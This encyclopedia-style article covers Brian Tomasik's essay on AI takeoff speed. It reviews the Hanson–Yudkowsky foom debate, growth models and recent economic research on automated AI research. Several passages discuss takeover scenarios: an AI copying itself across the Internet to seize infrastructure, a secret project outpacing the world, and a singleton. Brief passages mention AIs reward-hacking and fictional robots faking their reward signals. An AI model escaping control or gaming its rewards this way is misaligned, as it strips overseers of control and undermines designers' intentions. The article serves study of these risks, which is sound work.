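# Brian Tomasik's "Thoughts on Robots, AI, and Intelligence Explosion"

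## The essay, its author and the terms of the debate

"Thoughts on Robots, AI, and Intelligence Explosion" is a long essay by the American writer Brian Tomasik, now available from the Center on Long-Term Risk as *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014). Tomasik expects artificial intelligence to change the world gradually, through the work of many people. He doubts, but does not rule out, that a single project will build a machine that suddenly surpasses everyone else. He then asks what people who care above all about preventing suffering should do.

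Tomasik earned a computer science degree from Swarthmore College in 2009 and spent the next four years at Microsoft, where he used machine learning to improve Bing's search results. In 2013 he helped start the Foundational Research Institute, a think tank on reducing suffering in the long-run future, which became the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2020, according to EA Forum's *Brian Tomasik*.

People had been writing for years about the "singularity", a loose name for a coming period of runaway technological change. Tomasik writes in the essay that he had found no detailed analysis of how someone concerned mainly about suffering should view it, which he thought was a serious gap. He also wanted the discussion to include more people than the engineers and science-fiction enthusiasts who had started it.

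His own values explain why the gap bothered him. In *History of this website*, a page on his site Essays on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik recalls that until 2006 he was an ordinary utilitarian who thought creating new happy beings was a moral priority. The writings of the philosopher David Pearce and conversations with a friend then persuaded him that happiness could not compare with the awfulness of something like torture. This kind of view is suffering-focused, meaning that it gives priority to preventing suffering, especially extreme suffering, over creating happiness. On the same site, he pictures his altruistic values as a parliament and gives 90% of the seats to a negative utilitarianism concerned with extreme suffering. The other 10% go to happiness, love, knowledge and whatever else agents care about. He leans toward a threshold view, in which small everyday pains hardly matter but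 no amount of pleasure can outweigh the worst pains.

Someone with these values also has to ask what happens if humanity survives the arrival of advanced AI. A surviving civilization might spread through the galaxy and create suffering on an astronomical scale, a danger usually called "s-risk". Some of that suffering might be hard to recognize. Tomasik has written elsewhere about "suffering subroutines", processes inside a larger computer system that might themselves suffer in a way that matters morally.

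### Titles, dates and versions

Tomasik dates the first version to 14 May 2014 and the last update to 3 January 2019. The institute hosts the text at two web addresses, one of which still contains the words of the older title. There is also a PDF, and an early podcast recording by Tomasik that lacks several of the later sections. The written version combines passages from different dates. For instance, a note from February 2015 follows paragraphs that date mostly from May 2014.

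The essay cannot have first appeared on reducing-suffering.org, where Tomasik now lists it under "The future". His site, Essays on Reducing Suffering, was at utilitarian-essays.com until September or October 2014, some months after the essay's date. A bibliographic entry under Tomasik on Pablo Stafforini's website dates the essay to 14 May 2014 and credits the Center on Long-Term Risk, but the institute did not have that name until 2020. The entry therefore leaves open whether the essay was first published on Tomasik's older domain or on the institute's own site.

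The abstract in Stafforini's entry describes AI as "likely" to transform the world later this century, where the summary on the web page uses "will". The abstract also omits the soft takeoff, so someone who read only the abstract would not learn that the essay takes a side on takeoff.

### Hanson, Yudkowsky and "foom"

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do roughly all the mental work a person can. "Takeoff" is the transition from human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. The term is slightly awkward for what Tomasik expects, because he doubts that human-level AI will arrive at a single moment.

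For the arguments about takeoff, Tomasik refers readers to a debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The two argued in 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared, and again in person in 2011. Their exchange fills most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

Both men accepted that there might be an intelligence explosion, in which AI ability grows at an accelerating rate because AI systems improve AI systems. The mathematician I. J. Good had described this loop decades earlier, reasoning that a machine smarter than its designers would also be better than they are at designing machines. In Yudkowsky's version, an AI that rewrites its own code differs from earlier sources of improvement because it would improve its own ability to make improvements. Evolution built better brains but kept working in much the same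 way, and human brains built better science but stayed as they were.

Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with a bond. If the holder spends the interest, total returns grow linearly, y = mt. If the holder reinvests it, growth depends on how much has already accumulated, dy/dt = my, so the total grows exponentially, y = e^(mt). Compound growth alone would not be alarming, since economies already grow that way. But he also claimed that progress which is exponential with human researchers of fixed ability should become steeper still once the researchers improve too. He expected such a process either to fizzle out or to "go FOOM", and to climb gently only under a narrow range of conditions.

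Hanson found this mathematics unpersuasive. He argued that a model of any two things that speed each other up will show explosive growth if it leaves out diminishing returns. Real growth, he said, usually involves dozens of factors, which have usually added up to steady exponential growth with rare jumps. He took Yudkowsky to be proposing that one AI could go from unimportant to world-conquering within about a week, and estimated that its capacity would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or some sixty doublings. Yudkowsky answered that this didn't sound right. He imagined some years of work to bring the AI to a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of improvement before it mastered nanotechnology, and more after that.

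Kaj Sotala's summary, printed in the same book, gives both men's estimates of the chance that a single hand-coded AI would change suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and Yudkowsky above 10%. These bounds don't show exactly how far apart the two were, but they do show that the argument was about probabilities. Hanson said in 2011 that he was glad to have people working on the possibility.

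### Speed, leadership and control

Tomasik defines a hard takeoff as one in which a single computer, or group of computers, quickly reaches superintelligence by itself. In a soft takeoff, AI transforms society as a whole in a more distributed and continuous way. Each definition combines a claim about speed with a claim about who is in the lead, and one can be true without the other.

In the original debate, how fast the transition would be and whether a single project would lead it were separate questions. Yudkowsky wrote that a foom lasting two years would still support his argument. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that he was still talking about a *local* foom, and that keeping a secret for two years is difficult but not unheard of. Hanson also expected the transition to be fast by the standards of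 today's economy. He thought the most likely cause was whole-brain emulation, running a detailed copy of a particular brain on a computer, and he expected no single player to dominate quickly. Knowing only how long the transition took would therefore not settle who was right, since a two-year foom led by one project would support Yudkowsky and a much faster economy with many competing participants would support Hanson.

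Hanson and Yudkowsky debated at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon control a much larger fraction of the world than the first farmers or the first industrialists had. The audience favored Yudkowsky 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson 33 to 32 after it, by which point many more people were undecided.

Hanson later described the local scenario more exactly in his book *The Age of Em*, in a passage reproduced in Muehlhauser (2016), *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. In it, one AI system and a small supporting team start with resources that are tiny on a world scale. They find a powerful set of innovations in AI design and keep it secret. Within days to months they are better at innovation, or at theft, than everyone else combined. Hanson finds this hard to believe largely because "everyone else"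 includes all the other AIs. More recently, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) also separate the growth process from the question of who benefits. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* starts from AI systems that can design and build more capable ones, and discusses the distribution of power under its own heading.

Whether humans keep control is another question. In 2008 Hanson published a list of conditions that help one competitor dominate the rest and called it "Friendliness Factors". Yudkowsky objected to the title because he used "Friendly" to describe an AI's final values and behavior. In his view, a mind more powerful than all its rivals could be perfectly Friendly if it didn't kill people or order them around. He thought "Local vs. Global Takeoff" would have been a better name.

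Tomasik calls an AI "controlled" if some group of humans controls it, whatever that group's values are, and "uncontrolled", or "rogue", if no group does. A cruel government with an obedient superintelligence would therefore have a controlled AI. A soft takeoff does not guarantee control. Tomasik thinks that even a human-level AI might take over human infrastructure without a foom if it could spread copies of itself over the Internet, and he finds takeovers of this general kind more plausible than a rapidly self-improving superintelligence.

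He also grants that hard and soft takeoff differ only in degree, and that duration may not be the best way to sort the scenarios. He thinks the "more relevant question" is whether a few developers of a "seed AI", the initial system from which the rest grows, will mostly control the outcome, or whether society at large will shape how people build and use the technology. The answer matters to him because it affects whom altruists should try to influence. If a few developers will have most of the control, the targets are a small circle of experts and their military or corporate bosses. If society will shape the technology, they are governments and wider social forces.

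### How Tomasik changed his mind

Tomasik was not always sceptical of foom. In the fall of 2005 a friend pointed him to *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. He found the book astonishing and assumed that Kurzweil was crazy. The next year he discovered Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He began to follow the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), but was too embarrassed by its name to mention it to people.

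Studying machine learning at first made Tomasik more doubtful about AGI. The programs looked like "just a bunch of hacks", statistics with a more exciting name. Cognitive science changed his mind, because the brain's algorithms could look just as dumb up close. If brains were also simple parts in a complicated arrangement, general AI might come from a lot of narrow AI, cleverly combined. This made AGI seem possible and a gradual route to it easy to imagine, though he had not yet concluded that AGI would arrive that way.

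Tomasik long accepted Yudkowsky's view of takeoff because, he says, he respected Yudkowsky's opinions and "didn't ponder the details too closely". In early 2014 a friend argued that computing power is a severe limit on human-level minds, so advances would come slowly and would spread through society instead of staying with one team of developers. Tomasik read more of the AI literature and came to think this was pretty likely to be right. He wrote the first version of the essay in May 2014, only months after adopting this view.

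The friend challenged Yudkowsky on a weak point in his argument. In 2008 Yudkowsky had suspected that a roughly human-level mind could run on an ordinary desktop computer, perhaps even one from 1996. He called this a rough eyeball estimate with no real numbers behind it. If he was right, hardware would barely limit a self-improving AI, and one with access to a large cluster could grow enormously. If human-level minds need far more computing power than that, self-improvement would be much slower.

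The friend's point less clearly supports the second half of the conclusion. Scarce computing power slows everyone down, but it spreads AI through society only if no single company or government can buy most of the computers. Tomasik has other arguments for expecting many actors, and the case for a soft takeoff depends on those as much as on hardware.

### A hedged thesis, and a singleton at the end

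Tomasik's thesis is modest. He expects a soft takeoff but says a hard one "shouldn't be ruled out". He says that he is not an expert on all the arguments and that his views remain very open to change. He allows that governments might take over AI research and keep it secret, as with the Manhattan Project, but he would still expect the teams inside to advance in small steps. Neither of his definitions quite covers this case, in which progress would be gradual but not distributed.

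Tomasik also assigns probabilities to these beliefs in a table at Essays on Reducing Suffering. He gives 70% to a soft takeoff and 72% to the Earth eventually coming under some sort of singleton, a single decision-making power that controls the world, whether one agent or a stable agreement among several. The table is undated, though one row refers to the state of the global-warming debate in 2015. He warns that most of the figures are quick guesses from intuition, so the difference between 70% and 72% is not meaningful.

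Still, the two numbers together imply that power may not stay dispersed after a soft takeoff. If both describe the same range of futures, the probability of a soft takeoff *and* a singleton must be at least 42%, since 0.70 + 0.72 − 1 = 0.42. Even if every other kind of takeoff ends in a singleton, Tomasik would still expect one after about 60% of soft takeoffs.

His reasons depend little on speed. Even in a gradual transition, he thinks, humans would at some point be unable to keep up with the pace of AI thinking and would have to hand control to emulated humans, AIs they trust or some mixture. Many systems of similar ability might then keep one another in check for a while. But an agent that gathers central authority is unlikely to lose it to a revolt from within, because a computer can reprogram its servants to want to obey, while a human king must always fear his. He considers competition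 less stable than a singleton because sooner or later one faction wins or the factions reach a lasting agreement, and he does not expect competition to return after that. He can, however, imagine an agreement breaking down if the factions still want different things.

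## Why Tomasik expected a gradual and distributed takeoff

### The growth equations

People who expect a hard takeoff often argue that AI development will change fundamentally once AI systems can improve themselves. Tomasik expresses this argument in two equations, where I(t) is the intelligence of AI at time t. While humans build AI, their ability stays about the same, so dI/dt = c and intelligence grows linearly. Once AI builds AI, the designers get smarter as AI improves, so dI/dt = kI and intelligence grows exponentially.

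An exponential curve eventually overtakes any straight line, but this can take a long time. Suppose, for illustration, that both curves start at 1 and that human engineers add 1 unit a year. The line is then I = 1 + t and the exponential is I = e^(kt). With k = 0.5, the exponential overtakes the line after about two and a half years. With k = 0.05, it takes about 90 years, and the line's lead grows for the first 60. Progress wouldn't have to follow the slower curve, since humans could keep working alongside the machines, but the example shows why Tomasik says that the constants might matter.

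He also doubts that growth should be proportional to intelligence, since the problems may get much harder. A more general equation is dI/dt = kI^p, where p describes the returns to research. Doubling AI's intelligence makes progress 2^p times as fast. With k = 0.05 and a starting value of 1 again, intelligence reaches about 148 after a century if p = 1. If p = 1/2, it grows only quadratically and reaches about 12. If p = 2, it follows I = 1/(1 − 0.05t), which goes to infinity in year 20. Any p above 1 makes intelligence infinite in finite time, at t = 1/((p − 1)k), but for p = 1.1 this takes 200 years. Real intelligence would hit some limit first, but the curve could still describe much of the growth before then.

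So the disagreement is largely about p, which depends on how one measures intelligence. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly. Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Tomasik's "linear" and "exponential" phases therefore mean little until someone chooses a scale. However, switching to a logarithmic scale does not change whether a curve goes to infinity in finite time.

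### Reasons to expect low returns

Tomasik questions whether the point where machines can understand and modify themselves is special, since humans already understand the source code of present-day AI and are much smarter than it. Improving something far less capable than yourself is usually easier than improving your equal, so if anything AI should be "exploding" now. Later it will have no smarter mind to imitate. Tomasik compares present-day AI to a company that is catching up with the market leader and can still reverse-engineer the leader's products.

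The company analogy doesn't prove much, but the difficulty is real. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that humans may struggle to give useful demonstrations to superhuman systems. In mathematics and coding, developers have partly got around this by letting models learn from their own successful attempts. In biology and other fields where feedback is slow or noisy, the lack of a better example to copy may matter for longer.

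A recent model also supports Tomasik's doubt about a special moment. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), self-amplifying growth begins when the research system crosses a stability boundary, rather than at a particular level of intelligence. This doesn't make an explosion less likely, since the boundary could be above or below human level.

Tomasik relies on Hanson for the claim that problems get harder. Schools teach the most valuable concepts first, so the value of further schooling falls off. Average IQ scores rose over the last century, but at a steady rate. Better computers made engineers more productive for decades without accelerating Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, because the design tasks got harder too. Schooling and IQ scores are weak evidence about software. The chip example is much closer to software, and systematic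 evidence supports it. Chan and colleagues cite research showing that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development all needed substantially more research labor to maintain the same pace of progress.

Magnus Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, quotes a similar argument from the software engineer Ramez Naam. Intel uses its own chips to design better chips, so it is already a self-improving system with abilities no single person has, yet its growth slowed as it got larger. This is a good reason not to assume that every feedback loop leads to runaway growth. But Intel still needed human engineers, whose brains did not improve with each generation of chips, and believers in a hard takeoff expect this to change.

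Human engineering projects also show diminishing returns as they add people, and some tasks have to happen in order. Tomasik grants that computers may cooperate better than people, but still with some overhead. He also cites "No Silver Bullet", in which the computer scientist Fred Brooks argued that no single development promised even a tenfold improvement in software productivity within a decade. Brooks's claim looks weaker now than when Tomasik cited it. Anthropic has reported that its engineers merged roughly eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although lines of code are a poor measure of productivity.

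Tomasik also quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who argued in 2017 that if one part of a system improves itself, other parts will become bottlenecks. This is an expert's opinion, but simple arithmetic shows how it could work. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) consider two necessary processes whose computing requirements add up, so that overall efficiency A satisfies 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂. If both processes need the same amount of computing at first and AI reduces one requirement to zero, overall efficiency only doubles. They expect such bottlenecks to produce "growth spurts" that stall until AI can also improve the other part.

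Whether this happens depends on which parts AI cannot speed up, and nobody has good data on that. Vinding argues that even if a million times as many agents were suddenly writing better software, hardware production and energy would soon limit their progress. That seems right for the economy as a whole but is less clear for AI research, which can get more out of the chips it already has.

### One project against the world economy

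Low returns would make a takeoff slow, but they would not by themselves stop one project from staying ahead. Tomasik has separate arguments for expecting a distributed takeoff.

Tomasik finds an argument by the AI writer J. Storrs Hall among the more convincing. To become a world superpower by improving itself, an AI would have to grow faster than the rest of the world combined, with its seven billion people and all the land, materials and machines they use. It would get further by selling what it does best and buying everything else. Tomasik observes that power-hungry people usually go to Wall Street, K Street or Silicon Valley rather than plotting world domination on their own. An AI might differ from them by thinking of a strategy that no human has thought of, which he doubts, or by copying itself across the Internet, which he takes more seriously. But he points out that a good way to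 spread is to become software that many people want to install, which would again mean selling on the market.

Hall's argument explains why a weak AI would trade, but it doesn't show that the AI would keep trading on equal terms, since the AI could use the money it earns from selling services to buy more computers and become stronger.

The other argument is that a small team would lack the specialists it needs. Hanson reasons that a project much better at learning in general would have to be better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning, which is hard for a small team. Anders Sandberg, a researcher on future technology, adds that growing knowledge forces people to specialize, so a group needs a certain minimum size to get far ahead in every area, and hiring the missing experts would make it larger. Tomasik's example is Google search, which no simple AI on a few machines could reproduce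 because it depends on huge amounts of data and years of fine-tuning, so a small project would have to use it as an outside service.

This is a good argument against the basement genius scenario, but a much weaker one against a large AI company. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI reached expert level in AI research at today's running costs, one leading developer's available computers could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such a company could supply many of its own specialists, although it would still need electricity, chips and data from others.

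### Six replies to Bostrom

Nick Bostrom argues for a fast takeoff in chapter 4 of *Superintelligence* (2014). Tomasik came across the chapter a few weeks after writing about growth equations. Bostrom had used the same symbols, dI/dt, but had mostly reached the opposite conclusion. Tomasik takes six arguments from the chapter and plays devil's advocate against them, while allowing that Bostrom might be right.

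1. *One missing insight might allow dramatic progress.* Tomasik sees little precedent for this. The most groundbreaking advances in machine learning may cut error rates by half or so, and even a theoretically perfect algorithm would need a lot of hardware or many approximations to work in the real world.
2. *Past some threshold, an AI might suddenly be able to absorb the Internet.* Reading ability comes by degrees, Tomasik answers, so a system that read like a six-year-old would have devoured the Internet before anyone built one that read like a ten-year-old. Humanity has also already read most of it.
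3. *Funding for hardware could multiply once AI reaches human level.* He imagines a factor of 10 or perhaps 50, which would turn one human-level AI into 50. He expects companies and militaries to invest massively before then anyway.
4. *More researchers might join the work, and work harder.* This too should happen early, and newcomers would need years of experience. The number of people working on safety and ethics should also multiply.
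5. *The AI's own improvements would at some point dominate, and growth would become exponential.* The world economy and Moore's law also have positive feedback, and neither has "foomed".
6. *A project could outrun the world because most of the world's research capacity is not focused on the project's system.* The quiz-playing system Watson took 15 people about four years, using tools that millions had developed. Tomasik thinks a world-conquering advance would be far larger.

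The reply about reading has held up well. Developers trained AI on Internet text long before it could do everything a person can, and Chan and colleagues expect the supply of such text to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. The first human-level machine will therefore probably not have a large amount of unread text to learn from.

The reply about recruitment assumes the new researchers are human, but copies of a capable AI would not need years of experience. Tomasik also doesn't really refute Bostrom on focused effort. He says the answer depends on how many people it takes to produce a radical leap in intelligence, and that this seems to be a main point of contention between the two sides.

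Søren Elverlin, who has run an online reading group on AI safety, answered these replies in a video presentation. Tomasik links to it in a note and says he agrees with some of Elverlin's points and disagrees with others, but doesn't specify which.

### From the village idiot to Einstein

Tomasik considers one of Yudkowsky's arguments for a hard takeoff among the strongest. It holds that the distance from a "village idiot" to Einstein is tiny on a scale of all possible brain designs, so an AI climbing this scale might spend very little time in the human range. The blogger Scott Alexander similarly points out that evolution took twenty million years to get from cows with sharp horns to hominids with sharp spears, but humans then needed only tens of thousands of years to get to nuclear weapons.

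Tomasik is cautious about what the dates imply. For most of those twenty million years, evolution mainly selected for traits other than intelligence, whereas human culture rewards intelligence heavily. He also cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who noted that our ancestors' brains were already about four times the size of a chimpanzee's before language, cooking or agriculture. Much of the human "foom" therefore came from culture, which Tomasik thinks changes more slowly than hardware.

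But he accepts the main point that fairly small changes to a brain can make a huge difference to what it does in the right environment. He still expects the step from human-level AI to AI much smarter than *all of humanity combined* to take years, if not decades, because hardware would limit it. He says this step could be faster if hardware became many orders of magnitude more efficient.

His other reply is that nobody works alone. One Einstein helped by a million village idiots would make faster progress than one Einstein with pencil and paper. Ordinary software is dumber than any village idiot, yet smart people already use it to achieve superhuman results. If human intelligence is 1 and an AI that can build smarter AI is 2, then our tools are taking us to 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, with no sudden jump from 1 to 2.

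Tomasik's view makes I. J. Good's loop look less abrupt, but he is considering how long an AI would need to surpass humanity as a whole, while Yudkowsky's argument is about how soon it would surpass the best individual humans. Both could be right, because an AI might go from mediocre to brilliant in months and still need years to outperform everyone together. People would then have little warning before it became brilliant.

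However, Lukas Gloor's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, also on the Center on Long-Term Risk's site, argues that the transition from human to superhuman intelligence could be rapid.

### Faster minds and more copies

Tomasik makes his largest concession on speed. Digital minds could run much faster than brains, so progress that was slow in "subjective years" could still be very fast in calendar years. For example, an advance that needed a century of thought would take one year if the thinkers ran a hundred times faster and never had to wait for anything. Tomasik imagines a human-level AI that thinks 10,000 times faster than a person, and so could do the work of 10,000 engineers if that work divided perfectly among them. He expects far more than 10,000 people to be developing AI by then, but the AI could also copy itself many times if it had enough hardware.

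Tomasik guesses that AI research could go at least ten times faster with 10 to 50 times the funding. Digital minds would supply the kind of extra labor that such funding would buy, and they might not need sleep. He calls their speed and the ability to copy them perhaps the strongest arguments for a takeoff that would seem rapid to human observers.

Tomasik does not accept a hard takeoff, for two reasons. First, Hanson argues that faster minds would give a one-time jump in output and not necessarily a higher growth rate afterward, though Tomasik admits that even one jump could radically change the balance of power between humans and machines. Second, and more importantly, he thinks any rich and technically advanced group "not too far behind" the first project could use fast minds too.

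So the soft takeoff he expects need not be slow. He thinks we can largely rule out AI rising far beyond human ability within hours or days, and he finds even months pretty improbable. But he suggests that the best scenarios to focus on may be those where human-level AI takes over within a few years.

### Recent research on AI that does AI research

Since 2025, economists have tried to measure the returns that Tomasik could only argue about by analogy. Ord sets out a common starting point:

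dA/dt = δL^λA^(1 − β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labor, and δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity. The number λ is 1 if doubling the researchers doubles progress, and less if they get in each other's way, while β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, A has an exponent of 1 − β, so growth is slower than exponential. But if AI does the research, more efficient software lets more researchers run on the same chips. L then grows in proportion to A, and the exponent rises to 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β.

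Tomasik's points about dividing work and harder problems both fit into this formula, but they no longer settle the matter. Progress can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, if the workforce grows fast enough. Chan and colleagues report central estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for the ratio r = λ/β in three subfields of AI research. This ratio is not the exponent p, but both pass 1 at the same point. They calculate that if r stayed in that range and there were no other bottlenecks, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. The estimates come from limited data and simple models. Ord also notes that a model of this kind describes an explosion of *labor*, with more and more workers, and does not address how much smarter each worker could become.

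Computing power may well limit an intelligence explosion, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate the "elasticity of substitution", which measures how easily research labor can replace computing power. If it is above 1, extra research labor can make up for scarce computing power, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits progress. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as research advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

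Their two models gave opposite answers. When they counted raw computing power, the elasticity was 2.58. When they counted how many experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models, it was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would make extra researchers almost useless without extra experiments. They had only 27 observations and had to assume that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing. The answer depends mainly on whether small experiments can show what will work in large models, and Chan and colleagues think the evidence on that is still mixed.

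Other tasks could hold research back too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better AI: more research per chip, and a smaller share of tasks that only humans can do. The distinction matters because even a million AI workers cannot finish a project if one necessary task still needs a person. The model leaves out limits on computing power for experiments and training, so it only partly tests Chollet's point about bottlenecks.

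Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether the loop already sustains itself. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They roughly estimated that progress would accelerate by itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers had reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is very likely too high. Even that figure works out to only about 9% per point over the 16 points gained since February 2025, so the loop was probably not self-sustaining over that period. But 9% is an average, and they think the effect of each point is rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They also think it is more likely to start in narrow, easily checked work, such as optimizing software, than across all of AI's abilities at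 once.

Even when self-improvement has high returns, each round takes time, which Ord calls the "generation time". If the first round takes two years and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into four years. But if rounds can't get shorter than some minimum, growth can't become infinite in a finite time, however much AI improves in each round. Leading companies' training runs can currently take three months or more, and Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. He thinks growth could plausibly speed up, settle into a much faster exponential and finally level off. This somewhat supports Tomasik's caution about the most extreme scenarios, but a much faster exponential could still overwhelm governments. In a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, Ord said that self-improvement probably won't ignite an intelligence explosion,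 and he stressed the word "probably".

These models mostly concern speed, and a fast takeoff could still have many participants, though speed makes it harder for them to keep up. If AI progress became ten times faster, a company six months behind the leader would be behind by as much progress as used to take five years. Tomasik's expectation that other groups could copy the leader's methods depends on how far behind they can be and still do so.

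## Forecasts about robots, software and timing, compared with events

Tomasik gave dates for many of his expectations, so they can be checked against events more directly than his arguments about growth. AI has advanced much faster since 2014 than he expected, which is strong evidence against his timeline but much weaker evidence against his view that AI would arrive gradually.

### When human-level AI would arrive

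In the essay on the Center on Long-Term Risk's site, Tomasik gives a roughly 75% chance of human-level AI within about 300 years, assuming no major disaster such as a global nuclear war. He would be surprised to see it within 50 years (by 2064, counting from 2014), and his median estimate is about 90 years (2104). He knew that expert surveys mostly gave earlier dates.

His table at Essays on Reducing Suffering gives an 80% chance that humans will eventually build human-level AI if nothing else disrupts civilization. Together, the two figures imply about a 5% chance that it arrives after the first 300 years and a 20% chance that it never does. It's unclear whether the 90-year median includes futures in which AGI never arrives. If it does, he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by about 2104, but if it doesn't, the chance was closer to 40%.

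Tomasik did not trust these numbers much. His estimates for new coding projects were often wrong by a factor of two and sometimes by four or even ten, and he expected forecasts of AGI to be no better. Someone whose median is 100 years should allow for anything from 25 to 400 years. Applying the same factor of four to his own median gives a range of about 22 to 360 years, starting around 2036. The low end is much sooner than the 50 years he said would surprise him.

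In practice he mostly corrected forecasts toward later dates. He assumed that technology would take longer than the media suggested, partly because people underestimate how long projects take and partly because bold predictions get more coverage. In Reducing Suffering's *predictions agi takeoff speed vs years worked commercial software* (2014), he writes that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel expects AGI "way too soon". But people are best known for underestimating delays when they have a plan to finish, and nobody had a plan for AGI in 2014. Allowing for delays also doesn't help a forecaster anticipate a method that works better than expected.

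Many others made the same mistake. Most experts were surprised by how fast language models improved in 2022 and 2023, according to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI. But some forecasts from the period look much better. In a 2016 survey described in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, 352 experts expected AI to be writing high-school history essays by about 2023, and by then it was.

Present-day forecasts put AGI much earlier than Tomasik did. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, defining AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Tomasik would have been surprised by AGI before 2064, 19 years after the last of these dates. Alexander relies partly on the growing length of the software tasks that AI can complete. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*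 (2025) found that progress on this measure in 2025 was on trend or somewhat above it.

AI had not reached human level in every area by late 2026. Alexander argues that it is already smart enough in one sense, since it can answer quantum physics questions that demand more intelligence than most knowledge work does. But it still gets confused, makes things up, lacks awareness of its situation and isn't good at acting on its own.

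It is too early to say that Tomasik's 50-year threshold has failed, but it will hold only if progress stalls for a long time, and the 90-year median looks badly wrong. His estimate of 75% within 300 years now looks too cautious. Tomasik doesn't seem to have published another estimate since the essay's last update in January 2019, and he may well no longer hold this one.

### Two invented histories of the future

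Tomasik also wrote two fictional accounts of how AI might develop, one beginning with military drones and the other with Silicon Valley's digital assistants.

| Period | Military robots | Digital assistants |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Almost every country has military drones. Some countries let them operate autonomously once they have directions. | Deep learning is widespread at technology companies, which try to infer a user's mood and situation. |
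| 2035–2040 | Major powers invest in AGI, and research worldwide grows to ten times its level of twenty years earlier. | Assistants predict their users' wishes very accurately, and people trust them with some mundane tasks. |
| 2065 | Mammal-like robots perform basic functions but often learn to fake their own reward signals. | Assistants do most tasks as well as a human personal assistant. |
| 2085–2095 | China wins a war with the United States that begins between robots. | Assistants are essentially copies of their owners, and courts hold the owners responsible for mistakes. |
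| 2100–2110 | Humans are out of the loop, and the AIs plan a Chinese empire across the galaxy. | The world moves too fast for biological humans to take part. |
| 2125–2130 | The AIs lock in a common goal and expand into space. | Countries led by assistants create a world government. |

He expected most of the first story to be wrong and said that the second could vary in hundreds of ways. He also pointed out that the military version leaves out AI that companies develop for profit, which he thought might matter most, and that it may make the machines too humanlike.

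The story about assistants has been more accurate so far, though its dates have been too late. Deep learning was widespread at technology companies by 2024, as Tomasik expected, but it could already do much more than guess a user's mood. For instance, it could write those high-school history essays. The 2065 milestone remains open, but a personal assistant does knowledge work, so if Alexander's forecasts are roughly right, AI will probably reach it decades early.

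Some problems from the military story have also appeared early, and without the robots. Alexander notes that many current AIs already cheat or "reward-hack", which means getting a high score without doing what the designers wanted. Tomasik's robots go further and tamper with the reward signal itself, but he had the right kind of problem in mind. In his story, engineers respond in about 2070 by "socializing" the machines, teaching them norms as if they were children, partly through reading. The engineers find this harder than raising a child because machines lack inborn common sense. Alexander observes that language models already seem to know the complexity of human values. For Tomasik, though, a socialized AI would also have to *care* about those values even when nobody was controlling it, and it is still disputed whether present methods achieve this.

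### AlphaGo and the limits of games

Tomasik added a section on games after DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He argued that such victories gave little evidence that a world-conquering AGI could arrive within a decade or two.

A Go program can represent its whole world as a grid and consider every legal move. AlphaGo's "policy network" gave each move a probability. Outside games, the choices are almost unlimited. Tomasik's example is printing a string of fewer than 50 upper- or lowercase letters. There are about 10^84 such strings, more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. A program couldn't score them one by one, so it would need to plan at several levels, choosing what to write about before choosing the words, and it would need a model of the world to plan with.

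Yudkowsky, by contrast, thought DeepMind's work showed that one big insight could let a project leapfrog its competitors without trading with them, which Hanson had doubted. Before AlphaGo, the company had built a single program that learned dozens of Atari video games from the pixels on the screen, without experts on each game. AlphaGo used similar technology and borrowed very little from the tricks in existing Go programs.

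Tomasik agreed that a general tool sometimes makes many specialized ones obsolete at once. But few people had tried hard to master most Atari games before DeepMind did. DeepMind's program played Ms. Pac-Man below human level, and Microsoft researchers later beat that game by focusing on it alone. DeepMind's program also scored 0% on Montezuma's Revenge until researchers added a form of "curiosity" to make it explore, which Tomasik considered a typical small tweak. He thought AlphaGo could do without outside help mainly because Go is so simple.

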